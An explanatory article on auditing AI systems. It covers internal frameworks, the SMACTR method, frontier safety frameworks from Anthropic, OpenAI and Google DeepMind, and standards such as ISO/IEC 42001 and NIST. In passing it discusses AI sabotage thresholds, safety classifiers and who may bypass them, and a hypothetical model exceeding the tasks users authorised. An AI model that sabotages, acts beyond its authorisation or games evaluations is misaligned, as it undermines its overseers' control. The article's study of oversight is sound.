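# Auditing AI Systems: Internal Frameworks and External Standards, Before and After Incidents

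## What is an AI audit, and what can differ between audits?

An AI audit is a systematic comparison of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, with stated requirements. The auditor collects evidence and records which requirements are met and which are not. Companies audit their own systems, customers audit suppliers and regulators audit companies. Some laws also require a company to bring in an auditor. A much-cited example is New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that an independent auditor must test such a tool for bias before its first use and every year after that, and that the employer must publish a summary.

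AI auditing grew out of older kinds of auditing, which explains much of the confusion about the word. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act and directors had to give investors audited accounts. Shareholders could not watch the managers, so somebody independent checked the books. Workplace safety audits also began in industrial Britain, under pressure from trade unions, and compared a firm's conduct with both its own policies and the law. Quality auditing, which checks how an organisation controls what it produces, supplied much of the vocabulary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes many of the definitions in its general guide to auditing from its quality-management standard.

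The other ancestor of the AI audit is the "audit study", an experiment that social scientists have used since the 1950s to detect discrimination that nobody admits to, especially in housing and employment. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces this history. In a famous 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar invented résumés, varying only the names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. The algorithm audits of the 2010s extended this search for discrimination to software. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that systems for classifying faces by gender worked much better on lighter-skinned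 men than on darker-skinned women.

People still disagree about whether work of this second kind is auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits journalists, academics and non-profit groups with some of the most striking discoveries of harm, but notes that by convention their work does not count as an audit. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts such work if it examines a specific target against stated expectations and aims to hold someone to account. The second view is more useful because it classifies the work by what the investigator did rather than by who gave them access.

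### The parts of an audit

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far it meets the criteria. For example, suppose a bank uses a model to rank job applicants. Its hiring policy says that a recruiter must read every application in the bottom half of the ranking before the bank rejects it.

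The object of the audit is whatever the auditor examines, here the hiring tool and the way recruiters handled its rankings between January and June. The criteria are the written requirements the auditor judges it against, here that one sentence of the policy. For evidence, the auditor draws 200 rejected applications from the bottom half and checks the software's log for a sign that a recruiter opened each file. The log has no such sign for 31 of them. The auditor compares this evidence with the criterion to reach a finding, in this case a failure to meet the criterion, which auditors call a nonconformity (or a non-compliance, if the criterion is a law). Findings can also be favourable.

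If recruiters now read the 31 neglected applications, they will repair some of the damage, but the same thing will happen in July. A corrective action removes the cause. For example, the bank might change the software so that nobody can send a rejection until a recruiter has opened the file. A follow-up check then determines whether the change worked.

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) ask for audit criteria that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from the evidence available. "A recruiter must read the file" nearly meets this standard, although a log shows only that someone opened the file. "We hire fairly" is too vague to be a criterion until someone specifies what records would show that hiring is fair.

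ISO's definition also requires an audit to be independent, but the auditor need not come from outside the company. For Birhane and colleagues, employees can carry out an audit if the company keeps them adequately separate from the team that built the system. A developer who checks her own model does valuable work, but it is self-assessment rather than an audit because she lacks that separation.

### Evaluations, certificates and inspections

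Most AI developers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, such as measuring how often it answers correctly or produces something dangerous. The result doesn't have to be compared with a requirement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation operating it, and defines "verification" as confirming that a particular claim is true. An audit may draw on both. If the bank's developers report how accurately the model predicts job performance, that figure is an evaluation result. An auditor could verify the figure, and would then check whether it meets the minimum in the policy and whether the test used the applicants that the policy specifies.

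Researchers often skip that second half. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents about AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, and more than half did not specify an auditor's role. The review concludes that this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing. About two-thirds of the documents propose an approach rather than apply an existing one, and the search, run in late 2024, drew mainly on academic databases. The review is therefore better evidence of how researchers use the word "audit" than of what audit firms do.

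A certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. It is usually based on an audit, but an audit can also end in a list of faults and no certificate. Conformity assessment is the broader legal and technical term for the procedure for showing that a product meets its requirements.

Inspection is harder to separate from auditing. In ordinary use, an inspector examines a thing or place as it is on the day, often with official powers, while an auditor may also ask whether the organisation's procedures will keep it that way. But Lam and colleagues treat the US Food and Drug Administration's inspections as a model for external audits, and Raji and colleagues include nursing-home inspections in their list of audit systems. An inspection that checks findings against written rules and records the result has all the parts of an audit.

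Impact assessments are less like audits. According to Lam and colleagues, a compliance audit must reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, whereas an impact assessment can end in an open-ended list of risks ranked by priority.

### Model, product, organisation

An auditor can examine at least three parts of the bank's hiring tool and its use. The first is the model, the software that turns an application into a score. The second is the product that recruiters use, which adds a form that collects the data, a cut-off score and a screen that displays the ranking. The third is the bank's governance, meaning who approved the tool, who may switch it off, and whether anybody reads the complaints.

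An auditor who examines only one of these can miss a fault in another. Suppose that the online form drops the box in which applicants explain a career break. The model then treats parents returning to work as people with an unexplained gap, but an auditor who tests the model on complete data will find nothing wrong with it. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when someone examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. Davis and colleagues found an example in a published audit of systems that classify skin lesions as melanoma. It was presented as an audit of systems, but it measured only properties of the models, such as sensitivity, the share of real melanomas that a model catches.

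Mökander draws roughly the same distinction, between technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system does with different inputs, and process-oriented audits, which examine the provider's governance and quality management. He argues that a workable audit needs elements of both. Birhane and colleagues also include audits of the datasets used for training and testing, and "ecosystem" audits, which examine the people around a system. In one ecosystem audit, researchers held workshops on child-welfare algorithms with front-line workers and affected families.

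### Whose criteria, whose auditor, and when

Once the object is settled, three further choices remain, and each can go either way whatever the other two are.

The criteria may come from the organisation itself, as an internal framework, or from a standards organisation, legislature or regulator, as an external standard. Internal frameworks include the bank's hiring policy and frontier safety frameworks, which are AI developers' published policies on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. ISO explicitly allows auditors to use either kind of criteria or both.

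The auditor may be internal or external. An internal auditor is an employee of the organisation who is not responsible for the work under review. An external auditor is not part of the organisation, regardless of who pays for the audit.

Audits can differ in timing. A proactive audit is done on a schedule or at a set stage, such as before launch. A reactive audit is done in response to an incident, a complaint or a suspected failure.

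The phrase "internal audit" makes it easy to confuse the first two choices. A manager who says the hiring model "passed internal audit" may mean that bank employees checked it or that it was checked against the bank's own policy, and listeners tend to assume both. The two often do go together. Raji and colleagues observe that internal reviews refer to a limited set of compliance requirements and to principles the company chose for itself. But ISO defines an internal audit only by who conducts it, or on whose behalf, and leaves the criteria open.

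In the bank example, the external standard is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Combining the three choices gives eight possible audits of the same tool.

| Criteria | Auditor | Proactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's hiring policy | Internal | Every January the audit department samples rejected applications for signs that a recruiter read them | A rejected applicant complains, and the department traces what happened to her file |
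| Bank's hiring policy | Outside | Before launch, a consultancy checks that the bank ran the tests its policy requires | After a critical news story, the board hires a law firm to find out whether managers followed the policy |
| Four-fifths rule | Internal | The audit department calculates selection rates every quarter | The number of women hired drops sharply, and the department recalculates the rates |
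| Four-fifths rule | Outside | A consultancy calculates the rates before first use and then yearly | A regulator receives a complaint and calculates the rates from the bank's records |

Suppose the tool advances 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women. The rates are 20% and 15%, and 15 divided by 20 is 0.75, which is below 0.8. An employee and a consultant working from the same records will get the same number, but they may differ over which records to use and what happens to the result.

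When the consultancy checks the bank's own policy, the bank gets an independent judgement but still sets the standard. If the policy requires only that recruiters read the files, the consultancy can truthfully report full conformity while the model goes on ranking women lower. When an employee applies the four-fifths rule, the bank cannot weaken the standard, but the person reporting the shortfall works for the bank. Banks know this second arrangement well from the US Federal Reserve's supervisory letter SR 11-7, which requires model evaluations that Lam and colleagues class as internal audits, a form of self-assessment. The European Union's AI Act also lets some providers of high-risk systems assess their own conformity, while others need an outside body. New York's law is stricter, and the employee's calculation would not satisfy it even if it were correct.

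The terms for an audit's timing are easy to confuse. Cen and Alur distinguish retrospective audits, which examine past behaviour, from prospective ones, which take place before deployment or test situations that have not yet arisen. Whether an audit is proactive or reactive depends on what prompted it. The January check in the table is both retrospective and proactive, because it looks back over old applications but did not depend on a complaint. Brundage and colleagues use "event-triggered" for reviews that follow either a model release or a serious incident. A review after a release is proactive because the company can plan for it, while a review after an incident is reactive.

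In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" mainly for checks after deployment, which they describe as more punitive and focused on outcomes, and "assurance" for constructive work throughout development. They have a point about the connotations, but their usage doesn't fit well with a law that calls its mandatory check before first use a bias audit. They also acknowledge that earlier researchers used "audit" for both.

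### First, second and third parties

Auditors also classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In ISO's scheme, a first-party audit is one that an organisation conducts on itself or has someone conduct on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor has an interest in the organisation and is typically a customer checking a supplier. If the bank bought its hiring model, for example, it might audit the vendor. In a third-party audit, the auditor is a regulator or an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body.

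Writers on AI have adopted the terms "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" audit but don't agree on what they mean. They would classify the consultancy that the bank pays to check its hiring tool in different ways. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would call this a second-party audit because there is a contract, and reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, would call it a third-party audit so long as the consultancy is independent; for them, "second-party" can mean another team inside the same bank. Cen and Alur would call the consultancy an external auditor but not a third-party one. Birhane and colleagues would call it an internal auditor, because they use that label for anyone with a contractual relationship to the target, including the "independent auditors"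 that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to use.

A company can announce a "third-party audit" that another writer would call internal, without either being wrong. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, which gives a company some reason to prefer the "third-party" label. To know what the label means in a given case, a reader has to ask who employs the auditor, who pays for the audit, and who wrote the criteria.

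## How does a company audit an AI system against its own framework?

An audit is easiest to arrange when the company supplies both the criteria and the auditor. No outsider needs access to trade secrets, and the work can begin well before launch. The method goes back to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020). Inioluwa Deborah Raji, later the lead author of *Outsider Oversight*, was then a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google, and her co-authors worked at Google.

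The paper starts from the limits of outside audits. Journalists and academics could usually only feed inputs to a finished product and examine its outputs, and by then the product had already affected people. Employees can see the training data and the unfinished versions of a model, and they can recommend dropping a project before anybody uses it. The paper takes its audit criteria from AI principles, the lists of values such as fairness and privacy that at least 63 initiatives had already published. Most of these lists came with no way of telling whether anyone followed them.

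### Five stages, from scoping to reflection

The procedure has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR). Raji and colleagues illustrate it with an invented consultancy with two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

During scoping, the auditors read the product team's requirements document and its statement of the principles that apply, and they look for similar products already in use. They do little with the system itself at this stage. They then write a social impact assessment of how the product could change people's lives and how severe the harms could be. The assessment informs an ethical review of the intended use. The reviewers should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers often can't see their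 own assumptions.

During mapping, the auditors draw up a stakeholder map, which records each person's part in the project, and interview the engineers for a report called an ethnographic field study. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard tool in aerospace that lists the ways a design could fail and what would follow. For the abuse tool, a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. Even the smile detector, which looks less dangerous, could exclude autistic customers or people who don't smile in formal photographs.

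In the third stage, the auditors collect the documents that the product team should already have and tick them off on a design checklist. The most important are the model card, which describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. If a document is missing, the auditors may make the team write it. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors know to test older faces.

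The auditors test the system with inputs chosen to provoke the feared failures on the list, and record the results. They then fill in an ethical risk analysis chart, which ranks each risk by how likely and how severe it is.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles chosen at the start. They finalise the risk analysis and agree a remediation plan with the engineers, who might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off by default. The consultancy might cancel the abuse tool. All the paperwork goes into an algorithmic design history file, modelled on the file that US law requires medical-device makers to keep. The auditors condense this paperwork into a summary report.

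The procedure doesn't define how well a system must perform to pass. Raji and colleagues leave others to decide, for example, how much more often the smile detector may fail on older faces. Somebody at the company therefore has to pick a number before a principle such as "justice" becomes a usable criterion. Both cases are hypothetical, so they explain the method but don't show that it catches real faults. Raji and colleagues also warn that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management.

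Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues adapted the five stages to clinical AI in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022). In the same year, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published an audit of a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The system performed very well overall but made more errors on patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease, a difference that an average score would not show.

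### Who does the auditing, and who hears the result

SMACTR describes a single audit. A company that wants audits to continue also needs people whose job is to do them. The usual template is the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main body, promotes across industries.

Operating teams, the first line, build and run the product and are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, write the rules, advise the operating teams and monitor them, but still answer to management. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of both and reports to the board of directors, so it can tell the board that management is wrong. In the bank from the previous section, the recruiters and developers are the first line, the compliance department that wrote the hiring policy is the second, and the audit department that samples rejected applications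 is the third.

At an AI developer, the researchers who train a model belong to the first line. A safety team that sets thresholds and tests for dangerous capabilities usually sits in the first or second, and it can't independently audit rules it wrote or tests it ran. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that developers hired outside specialists to test particular models and obtained security certificates. These checks did not cover governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks, and the paper found little evidence that anyone was checking the rest of the organisation.

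The paper sets out four choices for a company that wants to fill the gap. The first is what to audit, because that affects the cost of everything else. The paper compares three levels.

| Level | What the auditor checks | How fast the result goes stale | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour, and whether filters block harmful outputs | Fast, as models and methods of attack change | High | High: an audit can hold up a launch |
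| System | Whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work in daily use | More slowly | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who makes decisions, who can override them, and whether warnings reach the top | Slowly | Low | Low |

Gomez and colleagues based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement, but their reasoning is sound. A model audit gives the most direct evidence of danger, but its findings soon go out of date. A governance audit lasts longer because committees change less often than models. It is also the easiest of the three to pass with a faulty product, since a committee can meet on schedule and approve a filter that doesn't work. Gomez and colleagues think combining the levels is most valuable, though the total cost is higher.

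The auditors could be employees, an outside firm, or specialists brought in by a chief audit executive inside the company. Employees are less of a security risk, while an outside firm looks more independent. The paper leans towards the third option, because the executive can see the most sensitive material and give the specialists only what they need.

A company can audit yearly, quarterly, ad hoc or continuously. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could launch between one annual audit and the next. Yearly checks may be enough for board procedures, but audits of dangerous capabilities would have to be much more frequent.

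Finally, the company decides what the auditors may see. Organisation charts and policies are easy to share, but they only describe what should happen. Internal reports and system documentation reveal a little more. To find out what actually happens, an auditor needs interviews and incident records, and ultimately logs, code and test results. Each step improves the evidence but also raises the risk of theft, because one more person has access to valuable material. A company can reduce that risk with tiers of access, time limits, or a clean room, which is a controlled environment for examining sensitive material.

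### From threshold to sign-off at Anthropic

Frontier safety frameworks could give such auditors better criteria than a list of principles, because they are meant to set thresholds and responses in advance. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, shows how much an auditor can check against such a framework.

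The process begins with capability thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A second covers models that could help develop new kinds of weapons that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A third covers AI systems that companies rely on so heavily that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage and raise the odds of a later catastrophe.

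The fourth threshold, automated research and development, is the most exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also crosses it if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. An auditor could check a growth figure against that, but would have to judge whether automation plausibly caused the growth.

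The next step is to test whether a model has reached a threshold, and Anthropic's policy deliberately leaves open how to do this. The company writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will decide the matter, and relies instead on "strong" arguments. One reason is that once models score close to the maximum on a test, it can no longer show how far they are from the threshold. According to the blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated in this way by the summer. But without a prescribed test or a pass mark, an auditor can only judge whether the company's argument is a good one.

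Safeguards are more concrete. For the first weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones. The existing protections include classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers, and controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers. The company also pays outsiders to find weaknesses and guards against theft of the model. An auditor can check whether each of these exists and is in use.

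Anthropic must bring all this together in a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must describe the evidence about the models, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose where the company departed from the practices described in the previous report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) was a trial of the format, published in October 2025. Its evidence mostly stopped at 20 August, ten weeks before publication. The current policy requires a report to cover the company's models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication.

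Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They pass their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. Normally neither has to approve it, but both must if Anthropic's case rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

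Under the three lines model, most of this is management checking itself. The Responsible Scaling Officer implements the policy, interprets it where it is unclear and approves the report on whether the risks are acceptable. Anthropic also promises a regular internal review of how it carries out the policy, but doesn't specify who will conduct the review or whether the reviewers will report to the board.

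The internal reviewers of the risk reports are closer to a third line. Anthropic published its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) alongside a review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, who were not among its authors. An internal Stress-Testing Team could read the passages cut from the public version and comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. The team also had access to the redacted text of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covered the model Claude Mythos Preview. The current policy requires "comprehensive internal feedback" but does not require reviewers to be independent of the report's authors.

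Other rules make problems harder to hide. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly summary of these complaints, whether or not they proved justified.

### Models that never leave the building

A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so an audit tied to the launch can come late or not at all. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before employees could use the model more widely as an autonomous agent. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), calls this an important and overlooked detail. A day is long enough to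 run a prepared set of tests and read some of the results, but it leaves little time to investigate anything unexpected.

The Responsible Scaling Policy adds a slower check. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. In its next Risk Report, it must then consider whether the decision to use the model still seems reasonable, even if no incident has occurred.

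### What the August 2026 report contained

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covered the period up to 15 July, 30 days before publication, which was the longest gap allowed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary on the forum LessWrong, lists the report's three subjects as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

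Anthropic raised its estimate of the first risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). It also disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than its top Mythos model and that it did not plan to release. It kept the rating for automated research at "low", though ai.rud.is noticed that it expressed less confidence in that rating than in its first Risk Report, from February. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had already concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

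Anthropic first deployed models with weapons classifiers in May 2025. The most useful disclosure for auditing was that, from then until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on contractors' chats with the models, 133 million conversations in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic raised its earlier rating for this type of risk, but to no higher than "low".

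A check of documents alone would probably have missed this. The policy required classifiers, the company had classifiers, and the right people had signed the February report. A system-level audit of the kind Gomez and colleagues describe would have been more likely to catch it, because the auditor would have listed every way people reach the models, sent a forbidden request through each one, and checked the responses.

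Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), took the report's admissions as mildly good news. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and would not have expected the company to reveal them all, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public version cannot check that assumption.

### Criteria that the company can rewrite

A company that writes its own criteria can change them. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an auditor examining the period covered by the August report would first have to determine which version applied on each day. Anthropic publishes a log of changes that makes this possible, and the board must approve each revision.

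The largest change came with version 3.0 in February. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level and the required safeguards weren't ready. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe.

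That may be the right strategy, but it leaves an auditor with fewer requirements to hold the company to. Carrying on without the required safeguards would clearly have been a nonconformity under the old rule, whereas now, if Anthropic fails to meet an industry-wide recommendation, it is expected to explain why in its next report. Some firm commitments remain, including one to delay development if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

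Even a simple duty can be hard to audit when its trigger is vague. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* (2026), an outsider's essay, accuses the company of breaking this rule. The accusation depends on when Mythos Preview counted as publicly deployed and whether it was significantly more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In version 3.4, the duty applies when Anthropic itself determines that a model is significantly more capable. An auditor can therefore check whether the company acted on its determination, but would need separate grounds to fault the determination.

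### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out a similar process but divides the final responsibilities more clearly. The company tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

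The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" in areas that include weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. Once a model has reached one, its developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before an external launch. Models with advanced AI-research capabilities also need a safety case before large-scale internal use. An "appropriate" governance body must find the safety case adequate.

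Differences in sign-off matter more to an auditor than the names of the levels. At Anthropic, the auditor can look for approval from two specific people. At OpenAI, there should be a written recommendation to compare with the leadership's decision, and any gap would be worth investigating. Google DeepMind's wording doesn't specify the appropriate body, so the auditor has to identify it first. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so its criteria, like Anthropic's, depend partly on other companies' behaviour.

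### What the frameworks promise about audits

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

Audit commitments were among the weak points. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a post in detail. Governance was where companies could most easily have improved by copying one another. A framework that combined the best commitment from any company on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%.

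The low totals need careful interpretation. Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, which rates AI companies, and adapted their criteria from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. A stricter or looser benchmark would have changed every score. The study also judged published commitments, not practice. A zero for internal audit means that the company's framework gives auditors no documented part in the safety process. The company may still have auditors, since large listed companies routinely have an audit department. The 34% applies to an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which the company rewrote after the study appeared.

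The wording of the frameworks is a more basic obstacle than the lack of auditors. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, so they cannot fail to comply with those commitments. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Even an internal auditor with full access and the board's backing would have little to measure against.

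A company that promises an audit can choose a narrow one. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. Anthropic limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer might check that the Risk Report came out on time, had all the required parts and reached the board, but would not assess whether the classifiers stop a determined attacker or whether the evidence supports a rating of "low".

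Anthropic's policy also provides for external reviewers to examine the reasoning and the level of risk. The company must commission such a review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Since April 2026, under version 3.2 of the policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review and must approve the reviewers. The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not requested one.

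Procedural checks are still useful because they are cheap and repeatable, and two auditors will usually reach the same result. They also make it harder for a company to quietly skip a step when a launch is near. But a board cannot tell whether the company's products are safe just from knowing that the company followed its procedures.

### When a company's own criteria stop a release

Internal criteria matter most when a company has to give something up to follow them. Suppose a developer's framework requires that, in at least 99% of tests, a model stays within the tasks users authorise. Its new model does so in only 97%, so the company cancels the launch.

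The decision would be good evidence that the criteria constrain the company's commercial decisions, particularly if competitors were about to release their own models and no regulator had intervened.

If the company announced only that the model had fallen short of its standards, that would be weaker evidence that internal auditing works, because outsiders could not tell which tests the model had failed or by how much. They would also need to know whether the people who ran the tests were independent of the team that built the model, and whether the 99% standard was in the framework before the tests began.

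An auditor could not tell from one refused launch how often other models had narrowly passed. To find out, the auditor would need the records of the launches the company approved, including any exceptions it granted. If the company later released a successor to the refused model, the auditor would also have to check whether the developers had removed the cause of the failure or had only retrained the model until it scored 99% on the same tests.

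## What do external standards require, and who checks?

Under an external standard, a company doesn't set its own criteria, but the standard doesn't necessarily set a level of safety that the company's products must reach. The best-known AI standard covers how an organisation runs itself, so a company can meet it while selling a product that works badly.

### Standards for organisations and standards for products

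A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation works, such as who is responsible for what and which records staff must keep, while a product standard sets requirements for what the organisation makes. In a kettle factory, a management-system auditor checks whether staff test the handles, record the temperatures and act when a handle gets too hot, while a product tester boils water in a kettle and measures how hot the handle gets.

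The factory could pass the management-system audit and still sell kettles that burn people, if its temperature limit for the handle is too high or its thermometer is wrong. The audit would show that the factory follows its process, which makes careless mistakes less likely, but not that the process is good enough. This problem is worse for AI, because there is no agreed way to measure many of the harms that people fear from a model.

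### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, the main management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can adopt it. Senior managers must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide the necessary staff and money. The organisation must decide how much risk it will accept, assess its AI systems against that limit and deal with any risks that exceed it. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, run internal audits, and correct the causes of any failure to meet requirements.

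An annex lists 38 controls, which are specific measures such as keeping logs, checking data quality and giving staff a way to report concerns. The organisation compares its own measures with the list, then records in a "Statement of Applicability" which controls it uses and why it has left any out.

ISO/IEC 42001 mostly requires an organisation to make decisions, document them and follow them. Its control on testing, for example, requires the organisation to define how it will verify a system and by what criteria, but doesn't specify the criteria. An audit against this external standard is therefore partly an audit against the organisation's own framework.

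A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, since ISO doesn't certify anybody itself. The company often picks one that already certifies its quality management or information security. In stage 1, the auditors read the policy, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability to see whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The company must deal with any serious nonconformity before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The auditors come back at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, and renewal requires another full audit.

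ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know and how much time an audit needs. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which bars a body from certifying a system it recently helped design. National accreditation bodies check whether certification bodies meet these requirements. A certificate from an unaccredited body can look much the same as one from an accredited body, so customers should check for accreditation. They should also read the certificate's scope, since it may cover one product line rather than the whole company.

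None of these steps obliges the auditors to test a model. Anthropic announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and later left contractors' chats outside its weapons classifiers. The public record doesn't show whether the certification auditors looked at contractors' access. They may have done their job properly without doing so, because the standard requires a process for choosing and monitoring safeguards but not a classifier on every route into a model.

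### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities. "Map" covers the setting in which people will use a system and what could go wrong there. "Measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response to risks. NIST lists outcomes to aim for under each function. For example, one outcome under "measure" is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results.

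NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify companies against it. A company can say it "aligns with" the framework after a thorough review or a cursory one. The framework's outcomes need precise thresholds before an auditor can use them as criteria, as do the AI principles that companies publish.

Kim and colleagues describe both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as guidance that organisations mainly use internally to govern their own systems. That description fits the NIST framework better. Both let the company choose the important numbers, but under ISO/IEC 42001 an outsider checks that the company has chosen some and keeps to them.

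### The EU's two routes

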